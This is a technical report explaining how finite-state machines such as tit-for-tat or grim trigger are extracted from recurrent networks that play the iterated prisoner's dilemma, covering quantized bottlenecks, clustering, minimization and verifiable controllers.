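# Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma

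## The repeated game, the network that plays it and the machine that describes it

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) in each of many rounds. This report calls the other player a player's partner, even when it is hostile. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study reciprocity, or how cooperation can last between self-interested players. In many recent studies the players are recurrent neural networks. Such a network stores its memory of the match as a list of real numbers, from which a human reader can learn almost nothing. Extraction methods replace this list with a finite-state machine, a small set of states connected by arrows. A reader can recognize strategies in the machine, such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move).

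### Payoffs and repetition

With the usual payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. In a single round, defection scores higher whatever the partner does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both players defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition helps only if the players cannot count on a last round. A player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it, hence nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore often let the match go on after each round with some continuation probability δ. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, sets δ to 0.9, which makes the average match ten rounds long. Other experimenters fix the length and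 make it large: Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, have their networks play 100 rounds and treat this as near enough to an endless match for networks of that size. (Their payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, which rank the four outcomes in the same order.)

How large δ must be for cooperation to be at least as good as defection depends on how the partner responds to a defection. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works out two cases with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one, the partner plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A payoff t rounds ahead counts for δᵗ of its value because the match may end before then. Steady cooperation is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ).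 Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, because its punishment is milder. A player can defect against it for a payoff of 5, cooperate in the next round for a payoff of 0 to restore the partner's cooperation, and then repeat the cycle. This alternation is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which beats steady cooperation whenever δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81 and cooperating 7.5, so grim trigger would sustain cooperation but tit-for-tat would not. At Crayton's δ of 0.9, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 30, compared with about 26.3 for alternation and 14 for permanent defection.

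Both strategies need only one bit of memory. Grim trigger records whether the partner has ever defected, and tit-for-tat records whether the partner defected in the last round. Garrido-Merchán points out that two players with no memory can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit is enough to make cooperation self-enforcing.

The bit can also come from the network's input. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained a feed-forward network, which has no internal memory, on six-round matches. It learned tit-for-tat, which was possible because its input in each round included both players' previous moves. A recurrent network that plays tit-for-tat may therefore be making very little use of its own memory, and we cannot tell how much from its play alone.

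### The recurrent policy and what it observes

A recurrent policy is a network that chooses each action from a memory vector, which it updates every round. The memory vector in round t is called the hidden vector, hₜ. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes the policy as two functions, which apply directly to the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

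1. Action choice: the network plays aₜ = π(hₜ).
2. Hidden-vector update: the players reveal their moves, the network receives an observation oₜ, and it computes hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ).

The function π is often a single layer that turns the hidden vector into a probability for each action. The function f is usually more elaborate, such as a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard design in which learned gates control how much of the old vector to keep. Crayton uses a simpler recurrent layer with 32 numbers in the hidden vector, and Weis and colleagues use a GRU with 128. Earlier rounds can affect the next move only through the hidden vector or the latest observation.

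Experiments differ in what the observation contains. Crayton's networks receive only the partner's last move and a flag that marks the first round. The networks of Weis and colleagues receive both players' last moves, so there are five possible observations: a start signal and the pairs CC, CD, DC and DD, with the network's own move written first.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes the reactive strategies of classical theory as depending only on the partner's previous move. A recurrent network also observes only that move each round, but it can retain information from earlier rounds. In principle, its next action can therefore depend on the whole history, meaning the sequence of moves it has observed so far in the match.

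If a network chooses its actions deterministically, the two kinds of observation carry the same information, because its own past moves can be worked out from the partner's. Many trained policies instead draw each action at random from the probabilities that π gives, so a network that cooperates 98 per cent of the time will occasionally defect. If the observation includes the network's own move, the next hidden vector can reflect that defection. Otherwise, the network can detect it only from the partner's reaction.

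### Moore machines and Mealy machines

A Moore machine has the same two steps as a recurrent policy, but a finite set of states replaces the hidden vector. One state is the start state, and each state has an action. A table gives the next state for every pair of state and observation, with the observations also drawn from a finite set. The machine plays the action of its current state, receives an observation, and moves to the state listed in the table. Tit-for-tat has two states, one that plays C and one that plays D. From either state, the partner's C leads to the cooperating state and the partner's D leads to the defecting state.

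Much of the literature on this game, including Gaffney, Harper and Knight's *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019), uses the Mealy form, in which the action belongs to the transition. Tit-for-tat then needs only one state, with two arrows back to itself, one answering C with C and the other answering D with D. The state can't supply the opening move, because no observation has come in yet. Users of Axelrod, a Python library in which many researchers run these strategies, therefore specify an initial action along with the initial state, as described on its documentation page *Strategy Archetypes*.

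Translating a Mealy machine into a Moore machine takes one Moore state for each combination of a Mealy state and an action on an arrow leading into it. For tit-for-tat, that turns one state into two. The count stays the same for the worked example in the Axelrod documentation, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects twice in a row and then defects forever. All the arrows into any one of its three Mealy states carry the same action, so it has three Moore states too. Comparing state counts across papers therefore requires checking which form each paper uses. The choice can also affect results. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, an older simulation study that implemented both forms, warns that the choice changes the mix of behaviours in a randomly generated starting population. The Moore form is the natural one for extraction from a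 recurrent policy, because π computes the action from the hidden vector alone.

### Minimization

A finite-state machine can have more states than its strategy needs, and extraction methods tend to produce such machines. Minimization merges all states that would produce the same moves from then on, whatever the machine observes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2020) demonstrates the procedure on tit-for-tat.

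The reduction starts with one state for each possible outcome of the last round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit-for-tat cooperates in CC and DC, where the partner has just cooperated, and defects in CD and DD. Sorting the states by action therefore gives two groups, {CC, DC} and {CD, DD}. The next step checks whether the states in each group lead to the same group when the partner makes the same move. From either CC or DC, the player cooperates, so the next state is CC if the partner cooperates and CD if the partner defects. From either CD or DD, the player defects, so the next state is DC if the partner cooperates and DD if the partner defects. Neither group has to split, so each becomes a single state, and the four-state machine reduces to two states.

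The group of cooperating states splits for tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Some of these states follow a partner's cooperation and others follow a single defection. Both kinds play C, but they move to different groups if the partner defects next, so they have to stay separate. For this strategy, Murase and Baek start from 16 states, one for each possible pair of rounds, and finish with three. The procedure always stops, and its result does not depend on the order in which states are compared.

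Koul and colleagues also merge two observations when both lead to the same next state from every state in the machine. For a network that plays tit-for-tat and observes both players' moves, this merges CC with DC and CD with DD, so the machine's transitions depend only on the partner's moves.

The reduction assumes that the player always carries out the action of its current state. Murase and Baek note that their minimized machines generally lose part of what a strategy prescribes after the player's own mistakes. One strategy in their paper reduces from 16 states to four if mistakes are ignored, but needs more than four to keep its responses to them. This loss could matter for a network that samples its actions.

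### The named strategies as machines

The table shows seven well-known strategies as Moore machines that take the partner's moves as input. Each state's letter is the action played in that state, and each machine starts in the first state listed.

| Machine | State | Next state if partner plays C | Next state if partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D |
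| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | D | D | D |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | C | C | D |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | D | D | C |
| One-round punisher | C | C | D |
| One-round punisher | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C₁ | C₁ | C₂ |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C₂ | C₁ | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D | C₁ | D |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov and the one-round punisher have the same cooperating row. While the partner cooperates they stay where they are, and a defection sends them to the defecting state. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this row the conditional cooperation element. Only the defecting row differs:

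- In tit-for-tat, the partner's C leads back to cooperation and D keeps the machine defecting.
- In grim trigger, the machine keeps defecting after either move.
- In Pavlov, C keeps the machine defecting and D leads back.
- In the one-round punisher, either move leads back.

The defecting row assigns one of two destinations to each of two observations, which allows four possible rows. Any two-state machine that starts out cooperating and has this cooperating row is therefore one of these four strategies, and two short histories are enough to tell which. After a defection followed by a cooperation, tit-for-tat and the one-round punisher cooperate while the other two defect. After two defections, Pavlov and the one-round punisher cooperate while the other two defect. This test fails for machines with more than two states. Tit-for-two-tats has an extra state, which gives it a memory depth (the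 smallest number of recent rounds that settles the next move) of two, compared with one for tit-for-tat, yet both strategies cooperate after the first history and defect after the second.

The payoffs explain Pavlov's row, which otherwise looks perverse. The strategy repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. In the defecting state, it earns 5 if its partner cooperates, so it keeps defecting. If its partner defects, it earns 1 and switches to cooperating.

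The choice of observation also affects how Pavlov recovers from a mistake. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating steadily and one defects by accident. If that player observes its own move as well as its partner's, it registers a payoff of 5 and defects again. The partner, having received 0, switches to defection. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation in the next round. If the player observes only its partner's moves, it stays in its cooperating state after the slip and starts to defect only after the partner retaliates. The pair still recovers, but one round later than in the first case.

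Zagorsky and colleagues list all 26 distinct strategies that machines with one or two states can express when they take the partner's last move as input. They use the name Forgiver for the strategy that punishes for one round. Players in their game take turns. The strategy tables also apply to simultaneous play, but findings about which strategy does well may not. For example, Pavlov recovers from mistakes against a copy of itself when both players move at once, but not when they alternate.

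Generous tit-for-tat is the same as tit-for-tat, except that after its partner defects it still cooperates with some fixed probability between 0 and 1. According to Murase and Baek, theorists proposed it because a single mistake between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. No machine in the table can represent this strategy, because each entry specifies exactly one next state. The stochastic Moore machines in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines* (2020) can represent it, because they assign probabilities to the possible next states.

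### Two questions about an extracted machine

When an extraction method turns a trained network into a two-state table, the label D on a state gives the machine's move but not the reason for it. The alternator, one of the 26 strategies listed by Zagorsky and colleagues, switches between C and D every round regardless of what the partner does, so its defecting state is not a punishment. Suspicious tit-for-tat starts in its defecting state, before the partner has moved, so being in that state need not mean that the partner has defected. One has to check which histories lead into a state and which lead out of it before interpreting it as the memory of a defection or as a punishment.

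A table that reproduces a network's play perfectly is compatible with quite different arrangements inside the network. Crayton put the same machines into network weights in several ways. In one version, the machine's structure is plain to see in the weights. In another, Crayton permuted, rescaled and padded the hidden units until the structure no longer showed. In a third, gradient descent found the weights from examples of play. Crayton used only networks that matched their machines on every sequence of partner moves up to a set length. We need evidence from the hidden vector to tell whether the network itself computes the distinction between the two states and uses it to choose its moves.

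## Making the network's memory discrete with quantized bottlenecks

A recurrent policy's hidden vector is usually slightly different after ten rounds of mutual cooperation than after eleven, even if the network would play identically from then on. To describe the network as a finite-state machine, we have to decide which of these differences to ignore. Koul and colleagues do this with a small additional network, called a quantized bottleneck, which they train on the policy's hidden vectors and then insert into the policy. They hypothesized that the continuous memory of many policies tracks a few discrete concepts, which a discrete code could expose.

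No published study seems to have applied this method to a network trained by reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The evidence comes from other tasks, although the machines for two of them are the same as the machines for strategies in this game.

### Training the bottleneck

Koul and colleagues first run the trained policy in its environment and record, at every step, the observation, the features that the network computes from it, and the hidden vector. A finite-state machine must have a finite set of observations, so when the observations are images, which vary endlessly, the features need a bottleneck as well as the hidden vector. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the partner has only two moves, so the observations are already discrete and only the hidden vector needs a bottleneck.

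The bottleneck is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. An encoder E turns the hidden vector h into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from that list. A quantized bottleneck adds a rounding step between them, which replaces each number with −1, 0 or 1:

b(h) = D(quantize(E(h)))

The rounded list is the hidden vector's code. A middle layer of B units allows 3ᴮ codes, which is 9 for two units, 81 for four and 6,561 for eight. Training adjusts E and D to bring b(h) as close as possible to h across all the recorded hidden vectors. This is much faster than training the policy, because the autoencoder processes single vectors rather than sequences.

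The decoder gives the same output for any two hidden vectors with the same code, so training tends to assign nearby vectors the same code and distant vectors different codes. This objective does not depend on the network's actions. If a policy stored a single past defection as a small shift in its hidden vector, the autoencoder could reconstruct the vector quite accurately and still erase the defection.

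The middle value, 0, needs a special activation function (the function that a unit applies to its summed input). The usual choice for outputs between −1 and 1 is tanh, but tanh is steep around zero, so its outputs rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues use this function instead:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At x = 0 the two terms of φ have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel, so φ is flat there. For large x, φ approaches 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An input of 0.3 gives 0.29 under tanh but only 0.08 under φ. If the quantizer rounds to the nearest level, every input between about −0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0 under φ, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 under tanh.

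Rounding also interferes with gradient descent, which depends on how a small change in the encoder's output would change the error. A small change usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing. Koul and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which rounds the numbers when computing the output but passes the gradient back through the rounding step unchanged. This gradient is only an approximation, but they found it effective.

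### From the bottleneck to a table

The next step is to insert the trained autoencoder into the connection that carries the hidden vector from one round to the next. The network still computes hₜ₊₁, but then uses b(hₜ₊₁) in its place. If reconstruction were perfect, the network's play would not change. Since the decoded vector depends only on the code, the current code and the latest observation now determine the next code. The network has become a finite-state machine, although its transition table is still implicit in the weights.

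Reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can add up as each round's distorted vector feeds into the next. If performance drops noticeably, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified network on recordings of the original network's play. They train it to match the original's probabilities for every action, which they found much more stable than training it to pick the same action. The probabilities also contain more information. If a policy cooperates with probability 0.98 after mutual cooperation and 0.6 after a defection, its most likely move is C in both cases, and its response to the defection is visible only in the probabilities.

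An explicit table comes from running the modified network again and recording each code, the observation that followed, the next code and the action. It has one row for every code that occurred and one column for every observation, and combinations that never occurred have no entry. An algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for machines with missing entries then minimizes the table.

### A worked extraction

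In an invented example, a network plays tit-for-two-tats and observes only its partner's moves. Its bottleneck has two units, each with three values, so nine codes are possible. Six occur in matches against varied partners.

| Code | Unit values | Move | Next code if partner plays C | Next code if partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ (start) | 0, 0 | C | k₂ | k₃ |
| k₂ | 1, 1 | C | k₂ | k₃ |
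| k₃ | 1, 0 | C | k₄ | k₅ |
| k₄ | 0, 1 | C | k₂ | k₃ |
| k₅ | −1, 0 | D | k₄ | k₆ |
| k₆ | −1, −1 | D | k₄ | k₆ |

Some of these codes differ only because the hidden vector drifts. The network is in k₁ before the first round, in k₂ during steady cooperation and in k₄ when the partner has just returned to cooperation, but it plays the same way from then on in all three cases. Likewise, k₅ follows exactly two defections in a row and k₆ follows three or more, but the network defects in both and responds to the partner in the same way.

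Minimization first groups the codes by the network's move, which gives {k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄} for cooperation and {k₅, k₆} for defection. If the partner defects, k₁, k₂ and k₄ lead to k₃, where the network still cooperates, but k₃ leads to k₅, where it defects. So k₃ needs its own group. The groups are now {k₁, k₂, k₄}, {k₃} and {k₅, k₆}, and no further observation separates the members of any group. These groups are the states C₁, C₂ and D of tit-for-two-tats.

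The extracted machine depends on which matches went into the table. If no partner in the recordings ever defected twice in a row, k₅ and k₆ never occur, and k₃ has no entry for a defection. The four remaining codes all play C, so minimization merges them into a single state that always cooperates. This machine agrees with every recorded move of the network but contains no punishment. A cooperative network that mostly met cooperative partners would produce such recordings.

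A researcher can fill in the missing entry by decoding k₃, giving the network a D as its observation and reading off the next code. But the autoencoder's training data would not have included any hidden vectors from after two defections, so it might assign a poor code. It is safer to record matches against more varied partners before training the bottleneck.

### Tests against known machines

Koul and colleagues tested the method on tasks for which they already knew the smallest correct machine. In their mode-counter tasks, the environment passes through four modes and the network has to choose the action that belongs to the current mode. The network cannot see the mode. At each step it observes a number between 0 and 1, which sometimes reveals the mode and is otherwise random. The three versions of the task call for different uses of memory:

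- In Amnesia, the number always reveals the mode, so the network needs no memory.
- In Blind, the number never reveals the mode, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the network has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the number reveals the mode only when a new mode begins. The network has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

The policies were GRUs with eight numbers in the hidden vector, trained to imitate the optimal policy. Because the observations were continuous, each policy needed two bottlenecks, one for observations and one for memory. Koul and colleagues tried four or eight units in each. Before minimization, the tables had six or seven codes for Amnesia, usually 12 or 13 for Blind, and between 23 and 91 for Tracker. The true machines have four states for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker, and minimization recovered them in all but one of the twelve extractions.

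The exception was Tracker with four units in each bottleneck, which ended with 50 states and 98 per cent accuracy. Performance was perfect when Koul and colleagues inserted only one bottleneck, so they attributed the failure to the combined error of both. A network that plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma would have only the memory bottleneck, so it would avoid this problem.

The recovered machines also show how each policy uses its memory. In the Amnesia machine, a given observation leads to the same next state from every state, so earlier observations make no difference. Tit-for-tat has this pattern too, since its next state depends only on the partner's last move. Grim trigger does not, because after the partner cooperates, it may cooperate or defect depending on earlier moves. In the Blind machine, all observations have the same effect and merge into one, as they would for the alternator.

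The second set of tests uses the Tomita grammars, seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s that are a standard benchmark for extraction. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and must accept it only if it belongs to the set. This task is closer to the iterated prisoner's dilemma because the network, like a player, has two possible observations and two possible actions. It needs only a memory bottleneck. The policies were GRUs with ten numbers in the hidden vector, again trained by imitation. The table gives the number of codes before minimization and the number of states after it, for bottlenecks of 8 and 16 units. Accuracy was 100 per cent unless the table gives another figure.

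| Grammar | Strings to accept | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2 | The pair 10, repeated any number of times | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 192 → 115 (96%) | 316 → 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of three | 100 → 12 (98%) | 518 → 11 (99%) |
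| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

Grammar 1 is grim trigger if 1 stands for the partner's cooperation, 0 stands for its defection, and accepting means playing C. Grammar 4 is a version that defects for good only after the partner defects three times in a row. The method recovered both machines exactly with either size of bottleneck. This is encouraging, but those networks learned from correct answers. A network that learned by playing against changing partners might have a less orderly memory.

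The failures occurred on the two grammars that require counting modulo a number. Grammar 6 needs only three states, one for each remainder after division by three, yet the extracted machines had 11 or 12. The network itself was 99 per cent accurate on this grammar. Grammar 5 needs four states to record whether each count is odd or even. The larger bottleneck produced exactly those four, while the smaller one produced 115 and lost accuracy. Koul and colleagues mention only grammar 6 as an exception in their text, but their results table also shows the failure on grammar 5.

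A likely reason is that in grammars 5 and 6, two different states always lead to different states, whatever symbol comes next, so one wrong code makes the count wrong for the rest of the string. In grammar 4, by contrast, a 1 returns the machine to the same state whether it follows zero, one or two 0s, so a slightly wrong code often does no lasting harm.

This matters for Pavlov, which also requires counting if the network observes only its partner's moves. Pavlov switches its move after each defection by the partner and repeats it after each cooperation, so it cooperates exactly when the partner has defected an even number of times. A network that also observes its own moves doesn't need to count, because the last round determines its next move. Pavlov may therefore be harder to extract from a network that observes only its partner's moves. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Pavlov is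 simpler than grammar 5 because it requires only one count.

### Atari games

Koul and colleagues also applied the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning on six Atari games. They did not know the true machines, so they could only compare scores. In Pong, the discretized network used about 380 codes, which minimization reduced to three or four states, and the machine still got the full score of 21. In the three-state version, each observation led to the same next state regardless of the current state, so the policy did not use its memory. The Bowling policy instead ignored the screen and played a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

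The method worked less well in Breakout, where the original policy scored 773 points. Inserting the bottlenecks cut the score to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it only to between 377 and 423, partly because reconstruction failed in rare but critical situations. In Space Invaders, the score fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430.

Minimization still reduced the Breakout tables from well over a thousand codes to between 8 and 11 states, without any further loss of points. The loss had come earlier, when the bottlenecks replaced the continuous memory and features. A small machine can thus match the discretized network exactly and still describe the original poorly. Before interpreting the states, one should check how much inserting the bottlenecks changed the network's play.

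### Controllers for formal verification

Later researchers also used extraction to obtain policies whose safety they could prove. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combined quantized bottlenecks with formal verification. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a task in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal its situation. The same team's fuller account, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), describes a loop of extraction, checking and improvement.

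1. They insert a bottleneck for the memory only, since their observations are discrete, and build a table from simulated runs. The result is a finite-state controller, a machine that can choose its actions at random with fixed probabilities.
2. They combine the controller with the model of the task. A program called a model checker then computes the exact probability that the agent meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.
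3. If the probability is too low, they examine the controller's choices in the situations that cause the trouble. Nearly uniform action probabilities suggest that the network never learned what to do there, so they train it on more data from those situations. If the choices are decisive, they enlarge the bottleneck so that the controller can follow the network more closely.

An example from both papers shows why memory size matters. An agent starts at random in one of three places that look the same, and it must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller that has one memory state and always moves up succeeds one time in three, while one that has two memory states and alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

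On a four-by-four grid with a moving obstacle, the extracted controller reached its goal safely with a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the established solver PRISM-POMDP. On a five-by-five grid, the solver ran out of memory, while the extracted controller achieved 0.95. The method also handled a grid task with about four million possible situations. Larger memories improved the results, but the gains mostly levelled off at a setting of six to eight.

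The method did worse on RockSample, in which a simulated rover has to inspect rocks before it drills them. In a medium-sized version, the extracted controller scored 15.0, compared with 19.2 for a conventional solver. Carr and colleagues trace this to the network's training, and extraction can't make up for a skill the network learned poorly. They trained the network to imitate examples from a planner that assumed full knowledge, rather than using reinforcement learning. Such a planner has no reason to inspect rocks, so its examples contain no inspections by default. For these results, the researchers forced the agent to check the nearest rock occasionally, a method they call far from optimal.

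These controllers can represent strategies that an ordinary Moore machine cannot. Their action probabilities depend on both the memory state and the latest observation, so generous tit-for-tat needs only one memory state. Verification would also work in this game. Two such controllers playing each other form a finite system, so one could calculate the long-run payoffs or the chance that cooperation returns after a mistake.

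However, the guarantees hold only for the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues note that they do not carry over directly to the network. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what the network itself would do, but it hardly matters if the controller replaces the network.

### Lexpop

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) also want controllers they can verify, but they no longer insert a bottleneck into the trained network. Their framework, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, samples more than a million steps of its behaviour and fits a controller to the recorded observations and actions. It fits the controller with either Alergia, an existing algorithm that merges histories with statistically similar continuations, or the self-interpretable Gumbel softmax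 network (SIG), which they introduce.

They designed SIG to avoid three weaknesses of quantized bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory cannot change at random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. SIG has a fixed number of memory states, which the user chooses, and at each step it computes a score for each of them. If p is the list of scores, the memory during training is

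y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

where g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature that falls as training proceeds. At high temperatures y is a blend of several memory states. As τ approaches zero it becomes a random choice of just one, with probabilities softmax(p). The formula contains no rounding, so ordinary gradients are enough.

Once SIG has learned to imitate the recorded actions, Hudák and colleagues compute its response to every combination of memory state and observation, then remove memory states that the controller can never reach. This leaves no gaps like those that turned tit-for-two-tats into unconditional cooperation in the invented example. The same approach is possible with a quantized bottleneck. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) treats every possible code as a memory state, whether or not it occurred in play. However, the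 computed response to a combination is still a guess if the training data contained nothing similar.

The controllers performed nearly as well as the networks in most of the seven single-model tasks, even though SIG used only three memory states. In a drone task, the network reached its goal with a probability of 0.61 and the SIG controller with 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the solver Saynt. Lexpop clearly beat Saynt on five of the seven tasks but lost on a version of RockSample, where the network had also done worse than Saynt. Alergia produced controllers of similar quality but usually with more memory states, up to 20. These are Mealy-style counts, so three memory states may correspond to many more in a Moore machine.

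Extraction was harder when one policy had to handle a family of related tasks. In a large obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained a version of SIG with continuous memory on the same behaviour, and it matched the original network. The loss therefore came from restricting the memory to a few states, not from learning by imitation. A similar comparison for a policy that plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma would show whether a small machine had left out something that the network's play depends on.

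Training a policy with discrete memory from the start would make extraction unnecessary, but Koul and colleagues could not train good Atari policies this way. According to the appendix of *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training SIG directly by reinforcement learning was much slower than training a continuous network, because discrete memory interfered with exploration.

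SIG learns only from observations and actions, so its memory states have no direct connection to the hidden vectors of the network it imitates. An inserted quantized bottleneck has the advantage of computing its codes from those vectors, so researchers can study what each code corresponds to inside the network.

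## Building the machine by clustering or by questioning the network

A quantized bottleneck has to learn which hidden vectors to group together. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes two other families of extraction methods. Clustering methods divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and turn each region into a state. Query learning builds the machine from the moves the network makes after chosen histories.

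### Dividing the hidden vectors with a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each number in the hidden vector into q equal intervals. A hidden vector of N numbers then has qᴺ possible cells, but the method only visits the cells that the network reaches:

1. The cell that contains the initial hidden vector becomes the start state.
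2. For each possible observation, the researcher computes the next hidden vector and finds its cell. A new cell becomes a new state, and the first vector to reach it represents the whole cell from then on.
3. The search continues from each new representative until no new cells turn up. Minimization then merges redundant states.

Suppose a network plays tit-for-two-tats and its whole memory is a single number h between 0 and 1, which starts at 0. When the partner cooperates, h falls to a tenth of its value. When the partner defects, h becomes 0.62 + 0.25h. The network defects whenever h is above 0.7. So h is below 0.09 at the start and after any cooperation, between 0.62 and 0.65 after a single defection, and between 0.77 and 0.83 after two or more defections in a row.

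| Intervals (q) | Cells reached | Machine after minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Always cooperate |
| 3 | 3 | Tit-for-two-tats |
| 5 | 2 | Always cooperate |
| 20 | 5 | Tit-for-two-tats |

With two intervals, the upper interval contains both 0.62, where the network cooperates, and 0.775, where it defects. A single defection reaches this interval first, at 0.62, so that value represents the state and its action is C. The next defection leads to 0.775, which is in the same interval, so the state transitions to itself. Both states of the machine therefore cooperate, and it never punishes defection. With 20 intervals, the grid creates more states than necessary, for example by separating exactly two defections from three or more, but minimization removes the surplus. Five intervals fail even though three succeed, because 0.62 and 0.775 again fall in the same interval.

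Different values of q can give different machines, so the researcher has to choose one. Omlin and Giles trained networks on strings labelled by a ten-state machine, extracted machines with q from 2 to 10, and kept those that classified every training string correctly. Of these, they recommend the smallest. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the smallest machines they kept misclassified 0.02 per cent of random strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41 per cent for the other machines they kept and 4.59 per cent for the networks themselves.

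The machines were thus better than the networks at the task, which helps if the aim is to recover the rule behind the training data. But a machine meant to describe a network that plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The natural way to adapt the method is to raise q until the machine reproduces the network's recorded moves, provided that the recordings include games against varied partners.

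The grid also scales badly to larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried it with q = 2 on networks with at least 50 hidden units per layer. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states. The partial machines covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000. At q = 2, the grid for a hidden vector of 128 numbers, the size Weis and colleagues use for this game, has about 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

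K-means clustering avoids the empty cells. It places k centres among a sample of recorded hidden vectors so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centres, and each centre's neighbourhood becomes a state. But the researcher must choose k in advance, and the centres depend on which histories are common in the sample. If double defections are rare, k-means may merge them with single defections, because doing so barely increases the average distance between vectors and their centres. Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters on networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, and the best machines only roughly matched the rule up to a nesting depth of three.

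### Splitting and merging by behaviour

A grid and k-means both fix the regions before anyone has checked what the network does in them. CrySSMEx instead uses the network's recorded behaviour to decide how to split the hidden vectors into states. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici adapt this algorithm to produce Moore machines. It starts with a single state containing all hidden vectors. If the output varies within a state, the algorithm splits that state by output. If the output is constant but the same observation leads to different next states, it splits the state by next state.

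On the one-number network, the first split separates the hidden vectors where the network cooperates (h below 0.7) from those where it defects. The cooperating state is still ambiguous, because when the partner defects, h moves from 0 to 0.62, where the network still cooperates, but from 0.62 to 0.775, where it defects. A machine built at this stage would give each arrow a probability equal to its frequency in the recordings. The second split separates the vectors near 0 from those near 0.62. Every arrow is then certain, and the algorithm stops with the three states of tit-for-two-tats.

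The probabilities in an intermediate machine can therefore come from a coarse partition, even if the network is deterministic. Jacobsson and colleagues show this with a network of 1,000 recurrent units trained to predict the next word of a sentence. Their five-state machine has one state for each class of word that the network predicts. After a noun and the word "that", the machine moves to the singular-verb state with probability 0.75 or the plural-verb state with probability 0.25. The network always predicted a verb that agreed with the noun, so it must have stored whether the noun was singular or plural.

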